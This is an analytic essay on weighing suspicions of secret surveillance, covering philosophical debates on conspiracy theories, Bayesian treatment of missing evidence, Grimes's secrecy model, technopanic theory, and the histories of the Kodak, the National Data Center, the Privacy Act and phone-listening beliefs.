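Pigden (1995) replied in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that Popper had refuted a theory nobody holds. Even people who see plots everywhere try to stop them, so they must believe that plots can fail. Many plots have also shaped history. In 1688 English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to bring an army to England, and leading officers of King James II deserted by prior arrangement. Failed plots can matter too, as when the unsuccessful 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev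 hastened the end of the Soviet Union. Pigden concluded that we should not reject an explanation merely because it involves a conspiracy.

Some of Popper's defenders say that Pigden misread him, and that Popper was criticizing a method in social science, not belief in particular plots. If they are right, Popper's argument is even less useful to an official who wants to dismiss a specific accusation. Pigden thought that officials did this. In the *Spycatcher* trial, in which the British government tried to stop a former intelligence officer's memoir, a lawyer suggested that the government had earlier let a friendly writer publish similar secrets. Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it, but Pigden considered it probably true.

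### When distrust has to keep growing

Conspiracy theories often start from what Keeley calls errant data, facts that the official account does not explain or that seem to contradict it. Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Timothy McVeigh, later convicted of the bombing, drove away in a car without license plates, and a state trooper pulled him over. Doubters asked whether a man who could plan such an attack would be so careless. A theory in which federal agents framed McVeigh accounts for both the bombing and the missing plates, so it seems to explain more than the official account.

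Keeley answers that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are always wrong. *Conspiracy Theories* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) points out that conspiracy theories also tend to have errant data of their own, so they rarely explain more than their rivals.

Keeley rejected the common complaint that conspiracy theories are impossible to refute because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. His reason is particularly relevant to surveillance. Conspirators try to mislead investigators, unlike neutrinos, which are hard to detect but do not try to avoid physicists. President Nixon obstructed the inquiry into the Watergate break-in, and investigators who gave up at the first contrary evidence might never have exposed him.

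According to Keeley, a theory goes wrong when it comes to require too much distrust. If the police, the press and rival agencies all investigate an allegation and find nothing, the believer has to suppose that they are in on the secret too, and each group added makes the theory less believable. Holocaust deniers, for example, have to reject so many independent sources that they have little reason left to believe anything about the twentieth century.

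Some fears about surveillance pass this test far more easily than others. An agency can buy location data in secret if a few officials and one seller keep quiet. Recording conversations on every phone for advertisers would require silence from phone makers, app developers, advertisers and the independent researchers who take phones apart, across rival companies and many countries.

Keeley set no threshold for how much distrust is too much, so a believer and a sceptic can apply his test and still disagree. He was also too confident that secrets get out. He thought no agency could hide a major secret for long because guilt or self-interest would lead somebody to tell at least a lover or a relative. But employees who believe a surveillance program is lawful and saves lives feel little guilt, and they may go to prison for talking.

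### Whom to trust when the records are secret

Buenting and Taylor (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, introduced the usual names for two positions on whether people should be suspicious of conspiracy theories before looking at the evidence. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Particularists, including Buenting and Taylor, hold that people should judge each theory on its own evidence.

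Generalists are wary of conspiracy theories as a class because anyone can invent a secret plot to explain almost any event and use its secrecy to explain the missing evidence, so there is no limit to the number of false theories. In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) defends this wariness while accepting that history is full of real plots. Particularists can reply that the poor record of the class is only a starting point, and that good evidence about a particular case should override it.

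Put this way, the two sides do not disagree very much, and some researchers have recently looked for a position between them. *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* treats only theories with certain features as suspect. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) instead defines a conspiracy theory as one that the testimony of better-informed people undermines. That makes generalism true by definition, but a person who suspects secret surveillance still has to find out who is better informed and whether they are telling the truth.

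Levy's *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007) makes the strongest case for deferring to experts. Nobody can independently check most of what they know, and researchers make progress through constant contact with one another. Levy argues that people who accept a theory the relevant authorities reject risk cutting themselves off from the community they would need to test it. He concludes that accepting such a theory is almost never rational.

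Dentith (2018), in *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, replies that Levy confuses authority with expertise. An institution may endorse an account for political reasons, and experts may be insincere or may be conspirators themselves. In the 1930s the Dewey Commission concluded, largely correctly, that the Moscow trials were a sham, and the Soviet government dismissed this as disinformation and a conspiracy theory. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) describes how people also fabricate the appearance of an official source, misleading experts as well as the public. Simpson and Handfield (2025) dispute Levy's later claim that unquestioning deference to experts is rational.

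How much weight to give expert judgments about surveillance depends on who can see the evidence. Thousands of engineers with no stake in the result can examine what a phone transmits, so their agreement is strong evidence. The people who know best what an agency searched for last year often work for the agency, so their denial is much weaker evidence until an outsider has read the logs.

Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) argue in *Conspiracy Theories* that people who hold false and harmful conspiracy theories have a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they know few relevant facts and the people around them supply only facts that fit. These believers are usually not mentally ill or even irrational. A belief can therefore be reasonable for a member of a closed group even if it is absurd given what the wider society knows. Sunstein and Vermeule add that distrust of official accounts makes good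 sense in a closed society, where the government controls information, but much less in an open one, where a free press exposes secrets fairly quickly.

Even open societies contain closed parts, such as intelligence agencies and companies that protect trade secrets. Sunstein and Vermeule cite the New York Times report of December 2005 on wiretapping without court approval as evidence that secrets come out. But the wiretapping had by then gone on for about four years, and the newspaper had held the story back for about a year after the government objected.

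They also consider false theories extremely resistant to correction, and they suggest that governments infiltrate extremist groups to expose members to other information. They discuss having officials do this under false identities, which would give the group a real conspiracy to discover. Later evidence suggests that infiltration may be unnecessary. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that short conversations with an AI chatbot, which answered each believer's own arguments with evidence, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%.

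The philosopher Quassim Cassam thinks this debate neglects politics. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), he argues that what people usually call conspiracy theories are a form of political propaganda, whose function is to promote an ideology. This helps explain why antisemitic theories persist despite refutation, and it gives readers a reason to ask who is spreading a claim about surveillance and why. But the motive does not settle whether the claim is true. A vendor's competitor or a hostile government may publicize a genuine abuse, and the officials who dismiss it as a conspiracy theory may have political motives too.

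### How much should silence count?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence, or its absence, should change a belief. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not make the suspicion stronger or weaker, however striking it seems.

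As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that phones record speech for advertisers. She talks to a friend about tents and then sees an advert for one. The chance of seeing such an advert is 50% if phones record speech and 20% if they don't, since advertisers also know what people search for and where they go. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50/20, or 2.5, which raises her odds to 2.5 to 99, a probability of about 2.5%.

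A researcher then monitors the phone's network traffic with a test that would detect recording nine times in ten, and finds no sign of it. If the phone records speech, the chance of this result is 10%. If it does not, the result is certain, assuming no false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, and her odds fall to 0.25 to 99, a probability of about 0.25%. She should now be less suspicious than she was before she saw the advert.

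The result depends on where she starts and how good the test is:

| Starting probability | After the matching advert | After a clean test that catches 9 in 10 | After a clean test that catches only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 22% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 50% | 71% | 20% | 56% |

Someone who starts at 50% and hears only about the weaker test ends up slightly more suspicious, without any error in reasoning. Two people can therefore disagree about the same evidence because they started from different probabilities. They can argue sensibly about those starting probabilities too, for instance by asking how often similar accusations have been true and how much the recording would cost.

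Repeated coincidences are easy to misjudge, because multiplying the odds for each one is valid only if they are independent pieces of evidence. If the woman saw ten matching adverts and multiplied her odds by 2.5 for each, the odds would grow more than 9,000-fold and she would be about 99% certain. But if an advertiser already knows from her searches that she likes camping, all ten adverts have the same innocent cause, and the last nine add very little evidence. She will also tend to remember the adverts that matched and forget the hundreds that did not.

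If a search would find a practice with probability *d* and gives no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the practice exists by 1 − *d*. A good traffic test has a *d* of 0.9, so finding nothing cuts the odds to a tenth. Secrecy lowers *d*. If reporters had only a one in ten chance of uncovering a secret program, their failure to find it multiplies the odds by 0.9, which barely changes them. Missing evidence therefore undermines a theory when people have made a serious effort to find it, as 1000-Word Philosophy also says.

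### How long can insiders keep a secret?

Outsiders cannot test many secret programs, and often the only evidence against one is that no insider has talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a model of how soon somebody would:

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

*L* is the probability that an insider has exposed the secret within *t* years, deliberately or by accident. *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's probability of exposing it in a given year. The chance that all of them keep the secret for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this second value as the average number of exposures per year. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to a power. It appears because the model treats exposures as rare, independent events, for which the chance of having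 none falls exponentially with time.

With *p* = 0.000004, *N* = 30,000 and *t* = 6, the chance that everybody keeps quiet for a year is about 0.887. This gives a rate of 0.113 exposures a year, or 0.68 over six years. *L* is therefore 1 − e^(−0.68), or about 0.49.

Grimes derived his value of *p*, 0.00000409, from the NSA's PRISM program. He counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders, took six years as the time until Snowden exposed the program, and worked backwards from the assumption that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by then. Putting those numbers back into the formula returns the assumption, so the result doesn't show that such a program has an even chance of staying secret for six years.

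Grimes also calculated *p* for two other cases. In the Tuskegee study, American public health doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. With 6,700 insiders, its *p* is almost the same as PRISM's. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI involved 500 insiders over six years, and its *p* is 0.000245, which is 60 times higher than PRISM's.

The model is most useful for testing claims of very large plots. If NASA had faked the moon landings and all 411,000 of its workers had known, the model gives a 95% chance of exposure in under four years, even at the lowest value of *p*. The model is much less useful for ruling out a small surveillance program. If 100 people know, the chance of exposure within six years is about 0.2% at the PRISM value and 14% at the FBI value. In either case, six years without exposure should barely reduce a suspicion.

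Grimes acknowledged that he used only exposed conspiracies. His data leave out secrets that were kept, so the true *p* may be lower. But he argued that his other estimates make *p* too low, because most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 3,000 did, *p* would be ten times higher, though nobody knows which error is larger.

The mathematics has problems too. The formula caps expected exposures at one a year, so even a plot with a million members has about a 5% chance of lasting three years. In one of Grimes's examples, the original conspirators gradually die and nobody replaces them. The calculated probability of exposure climbs to 38% after 29 years and then falls, which is wrong because the chance that somebody has already talked cannot go down.

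The model also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. The Tuskegee doctors had published findings in medical journals since the 1930s, but the study continued until a whistleblower's story reached the press in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI laboratory, first wrote several hundred letters that his superiors ignored. Information about surveillance can likewise sit in a contract or patent for years before anybody pays attention.

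### Judging whether alarm is out of proportion

A suspicion can be true and the alarm about it still excessive. Sociologists call intense public alarm that exceeds the threat a moral panic. In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed four indicators that concern is out of proportion:

- People cite figures that greatly exaggerate the problem.
- People fear a threat that does not exist.
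- One problem gets far more attention than another that is at least as harmful.
- Attention rises steeply although the problem has not become more serious.

Secrecy makes all of these tests harder to use. Checking a figure requires a true count, but the operator of the surveillance system may be the only one who has it, or nobody may have counted. Comparing problems can also mislead. If plate readers draw more protest than police command rooms, people may be worrying too little about the command rooms rather than too much about the plate readers.

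The fourth indicator fails when a secret comes out. Attention to the NSA soared in June 2013 because the public had just learned what the agency was doing, not because the agency was suddenly doing more. This indicator would make that reaction look like a panic.

In a 1986 article on the British alarm about mugging, the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made a more basic objection. Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing what a proportionate one would be, and nobody had specified that. Waddington concluded that "moral panic" was a term for criticizing concerns one does not share. The same problem arises with surveillance, because no measurement can establish how angry a city should be when an officer looks up a former partner's car.

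The objection is sound, but it applies only to part of a fear. If a campaigner says that faulty alerts led police to stop 10,000 innocent drivers and complete records show 100, the claim is inflated a hundredfold, however bad one thinks a wrongful stop is. Someone who accepts the figure of 100 and still wants the cameras removed may be making a different value judgment rather than a factual mistake.

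Separating the four kinds of claim helps to show which disagreements evidence can settle, and how much silence is worth for each.

| Claim | What to ask | How much silence counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Has anyone independent of the vendor shown that the system can do this in ordinary conditions? | A lot if outsiders can test the product, little if only the operator has access |
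| Use | How many people would have to know, and would contracts, budgets or search logs show it? | Little while a small group controls the records, much more after an outsider has read them |
| Harm | How many people suffered, out of how many, and how badly? | Little if victims cannot tell that surveillance caused their trouble |
| Forecast | What would have to happen, by when, and what would prove the forecast wrong? | Nothing until the date arrives, though expected early steps that fail to appear count somewhat |

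Suppose a resident suspects that the city's police secretly use face recognition on street cameras to identify protesters. Vendors sell such software, so the police could plausibly do this, but the resident should look for test results from street footage rather than portraits.

If police used the software to search for protesters, only a few officers and a technician would have to keep quiet, so years without a leak would hardly count against the suspicion. A purchase order for the software would make the suspicion more likely to be true, but it would not show that officers had used it this way. A refusal to release the logs is very weak evidence, because many departments refuse such requests whether or not they have anything to hide. If an independent auditor gets complete logs, checks them against the vendor's records and finds no such searches, the resident has to give up the suspicion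 or assume that the auditor and the vendor are part of the conspiracy too.

To test the harm claim, the resident would look for protesters whom police questioned or charged after a match, and for people who stayed home because they expected to be matched. A forecast that the city will soon identify everyone at every protest is too vague to test, but the resident can use the next two budgets to check a forecast that the police will connect the software to all of the city's cameras within two years.

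## Earlier scares: the portable camera and the National Data Center

Most forecasts about AI surveillance are too recent to check, but forecasts about older technologies have had decades to come true. Some writers argue that the alarming ones usually didn't. They call such alarm a technopanic, an intense public reaction to a new technology that goes well beyond the real danger. If they are right, legislators should often wait for the alarm to pass before acting.

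Portable cameras alarmed Americans in the late 1880s, as did a proposed federal data center in the 1960s. The camera made it easy to record people, and the data center would have made it easier to link their records. Privacy laws that are still in force followed both episodes.

### From moral panic to technopanic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the theory of moral panics in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts. In a moral panic, the media present a group or event as a threat to society's values, respectable people condemn it, and experts offer remedies. Cohen thought the public forgets some panics, while others lead to lasting changes in law and policy. His theory does not predict whether a panic will lead to a new law or whether that law will be any good.

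Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, applied the idea to digital technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He argues that technopanics depend on threat inflation, in which elites stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. In the typical argument he describes, a speaker presents something frightening, warns that it will happen unless the government acts, and concludes that the government must act. Thierer replies that the evidence for the danger may be weak, that a technology affects different people in different ways, and that education or existing law may address the problem with fewer drawbacks. He expects panics to produce precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm.

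Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn added a timeline to the idea in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. At first, they argue, few people use a technology and few worry about it. Privacy advocates then raise the alarm, and journalists and policymakers spread it until fear peaks. Fear declines as people use the technology and see its benefits, and eventually everyone moves on. Castro and McQuinn predict that laws made during the panic will be ill-conceived, and they partly blame privacy advocates for American delays in adopting smart electricity meters and electronic identification. They also point out that seven in ten consumers said they would not use Google Glass, a head-mounted computer with a camera, because of privacy concerns. That figure is evidence that the concerns were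 common, but not that they were mistaken.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben examines why research fails to settle arguments about new technologies. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Researchers have since asked nearly identical questions about comics, television, video games and social media. Orben argues that politicians gain publicity by opposing a new technology but leave scientists to find a solution. The scientists start almost from scratch with each technology, and by the time they have reliable evidence, the public is worrying about a newer one.

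On this account, legislators will usually act without good evidence or not act at all. Orben's example of a bad result is the restriction of American comic books in the 1950s, which did not end adolescent aggression. But waiting can also be harmful. Orben cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms become clear, society has often adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive. This is a serious problem for Thierer's advice to rely on learning and coping. Orben's examples mostly concern children and entertainment, where harm can take years of research to establish, but it should take much less time to find out whether one government agency has given its files to another.

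### The Kodak and the right to privacy

George Eastman began selling the Kodak in 1888. It cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 pictures, and customers sent the whole camera back to the factory to have the pictures developed. Photographers no longer needed a tripod, a darkroom or a subject who would hold a pose, so they could photograph strangers without asking. Newspapers complained about "Kodak fiends", and an 1890 item quoted in PRIVACY Forum's *The Kodak Fiend* (2012) called the fiend "merciless and omnipresent". At least one seaside resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and Kodaks were banned for a time at the Washington Monument. According to histories of the craze, President Theodore Roosevelt also briefly banned them in the capital's parks.

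The newspapers were right about what the camera could do, but "omnipresent" was an exaggeration, since the camera cost $25, several weeks' pay for many workers. Photography became cheap in 1900 with Eastman's $1 Brownie, which sold more than 150,000 units in its first year.

In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They observed that courts already let people stop others from publishing their private letters, even letters with no commercial value. They concluded that the courts were protecting the writer's personality rather than property, and that the same principle should cover a person's portrait and private life.

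When a customer had to sit for a portrait, a court could find an implied agreement that the photographer would not misuse the picture. In 1888, an English court stopped a photographer from selling a customer's portrait as a Christmas card, partly because it found such an agreement. A stranger with a hand camera had made no agreement, so Warren and Brandeis argued for a right that people could enforce against anyone, by suing for damages or sometimes by getting a court order. Under their proposal, the right would not prevent publication of matters of public interest, and people would lose it once they published the facts themselves or consented to publication.

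The gossip press probably did more than the Kodak to prompt Warren and Brandeis's "The Right to Privacy." The article discusses newspapers at greater length than cameras, and biographers have linked it to Warren's irritation at society reporters who wrote about his family.

New York's highest court rejected the new right to privacy by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). Two companies had printed the portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 advertisements for flour without asking her. She said the resulting ridicule had made her ill. The majority feared that creating such a right would bring a flood of lawsuits, but added that the legislature could ban this use of people's pictures. The legislature did so in 1903, after angry newspaper editorials. The statute made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade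 without written consent, and let the victim sue.

The statute closely fitted what had happened to Roberson, but it did almost nothing about the Kodak fiend, because a man who photographed bathers for his own album was not using their pictures for advertising or trade. Roberson's picture was apparently an ordinary studio portrait, so the case that produced the law did not depend on the portable camera. The case worked as a focusing event, with a sympathetic victim, a court decision many people found outrageous and a remedy the judges had practically drafted.

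The fear that companies would exploit people's faces led to legal protections, first in New York and then elsewhere. Georgia's supreme court accepted a right to privacy in 1905, in a case about an insurance advertisement, and most states have since done the same. The fear of snapshots in public places, which people had voiced alongside it, largely faded, and Americans may still photograph strangers in the street. In 2006 a New York judge dismissed a man's claim against the artist Philip-Lorca diCorcia, who had secretly photographed him in Times Square and sold prints, because the judge regarded the pictures as art rather than trade.

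According to Thierer's review, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015), Castro and McQuinn argue that social norms discourage many things that a technology makes possible. Their argument plausibly explains why the fear of snapshots faded, since most people with cameras learned not to point them at strangers in embarrassing situations. But norms did not stop everyone, and in 2004 Congress made it a crime to secretly photograph people's private parts on federal property. Snapshots were also fairly harmless because a stranger who found one usually could not identify the person in it. Face recognition software removes much of that protection, so public acceptance of the Kodak is weak evidence that people have nothing to fear from a camera that can identify them.

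### The data center that nobody built

In April 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale University proposed a national data center for research. The problem, according to Kraus (2013) in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, a history written at the US Census Bureau, was that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often did not know what existed. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, asked the consultant Edgar Dunn to review the idea. Dunn thought matching records mattered more than storing them in one place, since researchers needed to see how one set of facts related to another. A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the center in October 1966. The planners meant to give researchers statistics, not information about named people.

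Congress was already alarmed by then. Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, held hearings in July 1966. Kraus writes that the planners could not explain at the hearings how their center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Dunn had hardly mentioned privacy in his report because he assumed his readers knew that federal statisticians kept people's answers confidential. He later called the omission "a gigantic oversight". The writer Vance Packard told the hearing that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power.

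The press was harsher. The *New York Times* warned of an Orwellian nightmare, and a North Carolina newspaper predicted that the computer would eventually hold every citizen's school grades, personality traits, police record and credit rating. Gallagher granted that nobody intended to build dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", a fear of function creep.

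The most alarming claims about capability were wrong at the time. In January 1967 the Census Bureau told its advisers that it would be impossible to match most government records and very expensive to match the rest. Claims that the government planned a file on every American misdescribed the proposal, though Dunn's emphasis on matching made the mistake understandable.

Critics had stronger grounds for concern about the records agencies already had. A Senate survey begun in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files, including criminal histories and mental health records. Agencies did not always enforce their own confidentiality rules.

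Herman Miller, a senior Census Bureau official, replied in 1968 that there had never been a single scandal over the misuse of census records. He was treating the lack of scandal as evidence that the records had not been misused. That argument looked much weaker after 2007, when the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published evidence that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington in 1943. A wartime law allowed the disclosure, and the public had not found out about it.

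As a concession, the planners promised that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples, so it could never cover the whole population. They also began drafting a bill with legal safeguards, but nobody introduced it. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the budget office had stopped work on it. Public alarm was probably the main reason, but not the only one. Statistical agencies were jealous of one another, the American Statistical Association thought the plan went "too far, too fast", and a new president took office in 1969.

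Stopping the center did not stop agencies from linking records. A 1968 article in *Look* argued that they could already match one another's files, which was effectively a data center. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that the defeat left a gap that others filled. The decision also hindered research. In 2017 a federal commission recommended a National Secure Data Service to link records for statistical purposes, which was close to what Ruggles had wanted in 1965.

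### Watergate and the Privacy Act

After the center died, its critics turned to the files that agencies already kept. In July 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed five principles of fair information practice:

- An organization must not keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
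- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organization uses it.
- People must be able to prevent the use of information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
- An organization must make sure that its data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

Congress wrote versions of these principles into the Privacy Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on December 31, 1974. The act prohibits a federal agency from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, unless a listed exception applies. It also lets people see and correct their records and sue an agency that breaks the rules.

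Watergate is the obvious rival explanation. President Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974 after a scandal in which the public learned that his staff had kept a list of enemies and tried to turn the tax authorities against them. The act's sponsor, Senator Sam Ervin, had chaired the Senate's Watergate committee. His bill passed the Senate by 74 votes to 9 in November, and it probably would not have passed so quickly or by such a wide margin without the scandal.

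The law's content is harder to attribute to Watergate. Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights had worried about the data center in 1966 and later spent four years studying federal data banks. It found 858, with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, and some agencies refused to answer its questions. Ware's committee began work before the Watergate burglary of June 1972. Sweden, which had no Watergate, passed a national data protection law in 1973 after its own dispute about computers and a census. The scandal probably determined when Congress acted, while most of what Congress enacted came from the argument about computers that the data center had started. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) gives a similar account, in which government abuses and the spread of computers both pushed Congress to act.

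The Privacy Act addressed the accurate part of the fear better than the defeat of the center did, because it applied to every federal agency's files, but it had large gaps. Ervin wanted a permanent board to oversee agencies, but Congress settled for a temporary study commission. The act also has an exception that lets agencies share records for an announced "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. In 1977 the health and welfare department relied on this exception when it compared welfare rolls with federal payrolls to find fraud. Congress added rules for this kind of computer matching in 1988.

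The right to sue also proved weak. The Social Security Administration had given transport investigators the records of a pilot with HIV. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for emotional distress under the Privacy Act, even if the agency had broken the law deliberately.

### Inflated, or only early?

On March 20, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", with the stated aim of finding waste, fraud and abuse. As far as the law allowed, agencies were to give officials chosen by the president or agency heads full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to share and consolidate those records across agencies. That June, Guariglia and Trujillo (2025) warned in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* that the administration wanted a single searchable database, perhaps one that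 an AI system could query. Both work for EFF, which was already fighting the administration in court over access to personnel records.

The 2025 order seems to bear out the warnings in the 1966 newspapers only in part. It came almost 60 years later, and its purpose was administrative from the start rather than growing out of a statistical center. In 1967, the law professor Arthur Miller wrote in *The Atlantic* that computers would erase the line between statistical and intelligence systems. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) reprinted the passage as "eerily prescient", but Miller's forecast deserves only modest credit because he gave no date. Gallagher's broader expectation, that officials would face growing pressure to combine records for efficiency, has held up well. His claim that the proposed center would bring this about was never tested.

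A single database would also differ from what EFF later described. In October 2026 Schwartz and Trujillo wrote of a "chaotic" consolidation in three waves. First, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office initially led by Elon Musk, gained access to data. Agencies then shared data with immigration enforcement, and the government later tried to use combined data to purge state voter rolls. These separate transfers of data are serious, but they do not show that one system holds everything.

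The Privacy Act has been central to the resulting lawsuits. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the act by giving DOGE staff broad access, starting in January 2025, to its records on tens of millions of federal workers, retirees and job applicants. Trujillo (2026) explains in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that the office violated both the limits on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure. The judge found no support for the idea that a plan to modernize the office had prompted the access.

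That ruling took 21 months. By then many of the DOGE staff had left and the office had withdrawn their access. Judge Cote has yet to decide on a remedy, and the government argues that none is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). In a separate case in June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while the litigation continued. Other plaintiffs are still trying to stop transfers before they happen. Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data* reports that nonprofits have asked a court to stop the health department from giving Homeland Security the details of people who receive financial assistance. The 1974 law has let judges declare such sharing illegal, but it has been much less reliable at preventing it.

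### Does the technopanic label fit?

Thierer and ITIF are right that people exaggerated the immediate danger in both episodes. Their predictions about law do less well.

| Prediction | Portable camera | National Data Center |
|---|---|---|
| Fear fades as people use the technology (ITIF) | Mostly true of snapshots, not of pictures used in advertising | Untestable, since nobody ever used the center |
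| Alarm produces hasty precautionary rules (Thierer) | True of the local bans, but the 1903 statute answered a documented injury | True of the decision to drop the center, but the Privacy Act came eight years after the hearings |
| Good evidence comes too late to guide the law (Orben) | False, since Roberson's case supplied it | Mostly false, since Congress had surveyed the agencies' files |
| A panic sometimes leaves lasting law (Cohen) | True | True, though Watergate helped |

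The quick responses, banning cameras at a beach and abandoning the center, either disappeared or failed to stop the practice people feared. The laws that lasted came years later, after someone found a specific injury or counted the files. This suggests that legislators should use the time after an alarm to investigate rather than wait for the public to calm down.

Two episodes are a poor sample, and people have reasons to remember these two. Writers tend to recall the beach notices if they think privacy fears are silly, and Warren and Brandeis if they value privacy law. Histories are less likely to include alarms that led nowhere, or to a bad law that a legislature quietly repealed. Lists of panics also tend to omit accurate alarms, because people stop calling a fear a panic once it proves right. A fairer test would follow every privacy alarm in a given year's newspapers for several decades.

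Thierer's own history shows how easily an account of a panic can miss the laws that followed. He describes a panic over radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that a scanner can read at a distance, and writes that several states considered privacy bills but passed none. His source was an article from 2004, but Wisconsin banned the forced implanting of such chips in people in 2006, and California did the same in 2007.

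Even a complete list would not explain why a feared harm did not occur. In *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator, Tim Henwood complains that Castro and McQuinn ignore what the warnings achieve. He argues that companies learn from warnings what to avoid, and that warnings help form privacy laws and norms, so later products are safer. He adds that organizations routinely plan for serious but unlikely risks. If he is right, some of the predictions in ITIF's cycle failed because people acted on them. This can't be true of every failed prediction, though, and a defender of a false alarm could always claim that it worked. To make the argument credible, someone would have to identify a design or rule that changed and show that the warning caused the change.

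Critics also object that the label lets people dismiss a sound concern without examining it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a recent paper that cites ITIF's cycle, suggests that some ethical worries about AI will likewise subside as the technology becomes familiar. But the fading of a worry is poor evidence that it was unjustified, because people also stop objecting out of resignation. ITIF placed face recognition near the top of its panic curve in 2015, and others later accused the cities that banned it of panicking.

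The label would be more useful if the people who apply it said what evidence would show that it doesn't fit. In his review, Thierer praised ITIF's report but admitted that it avoids the question of which privacy harms are serious enough to justify alarm. He said that he and other writers also do too little to answer it. Without an answer, a critic of technopanics can treat any fear that fades as a false alarm, even when people have merely learned to live with the harm.

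## Phones that listen for advertisers

Many people believe that their phones secretly record everyday conversations so that companies can show them matching adverts. Researchers have been able to test this belief because it is about what phones do now, unlike the fears in 1966 about what a national data center might become. They have found no app that does this, though they have caught some recording video of the screen. Voice assistants do sometimes record people by mistake.

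### Why the belief feels true

*My phone must be listening!* (Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues, 2025) asked 886 smartphone users in 2023 how they would explain an advert that matched a recent offline conversation. In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a device had listened, compared with 57.1% in Poland and 55.8% in the Netherlands. In YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it's likely*, about three in five British smartphone owners thought unprompted listening likely. The figure was lower for a blunter question in Consumer Reports' *Is Your Smartphone Secretly Listening to You?*, where 43% of American smartphone owners said in 2019 that they believed their phone was recording conversations without permission.

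Many people think they have seen proof that their phones listen to them. Of the 300 Americans in the three-country survey, 233 said they had received an advert that matched an offline conversation. In India, 67% of respondents to a survey reported adverts that seemed connected to their phone calls, according to Moneylife's *Are Smartphones Listening?* (2026).

Segijn and colleagues found that people believed more strongly that their devices were listening if adverts related to a conversation appeared often or soon after it, or if they had heard of this happening to others. Some said the product was too obscure for the advert to be a coincidence. People who tended to believe in conspiracy theories were also more likely to think that devices listened, but skill with technology made no significant difference.

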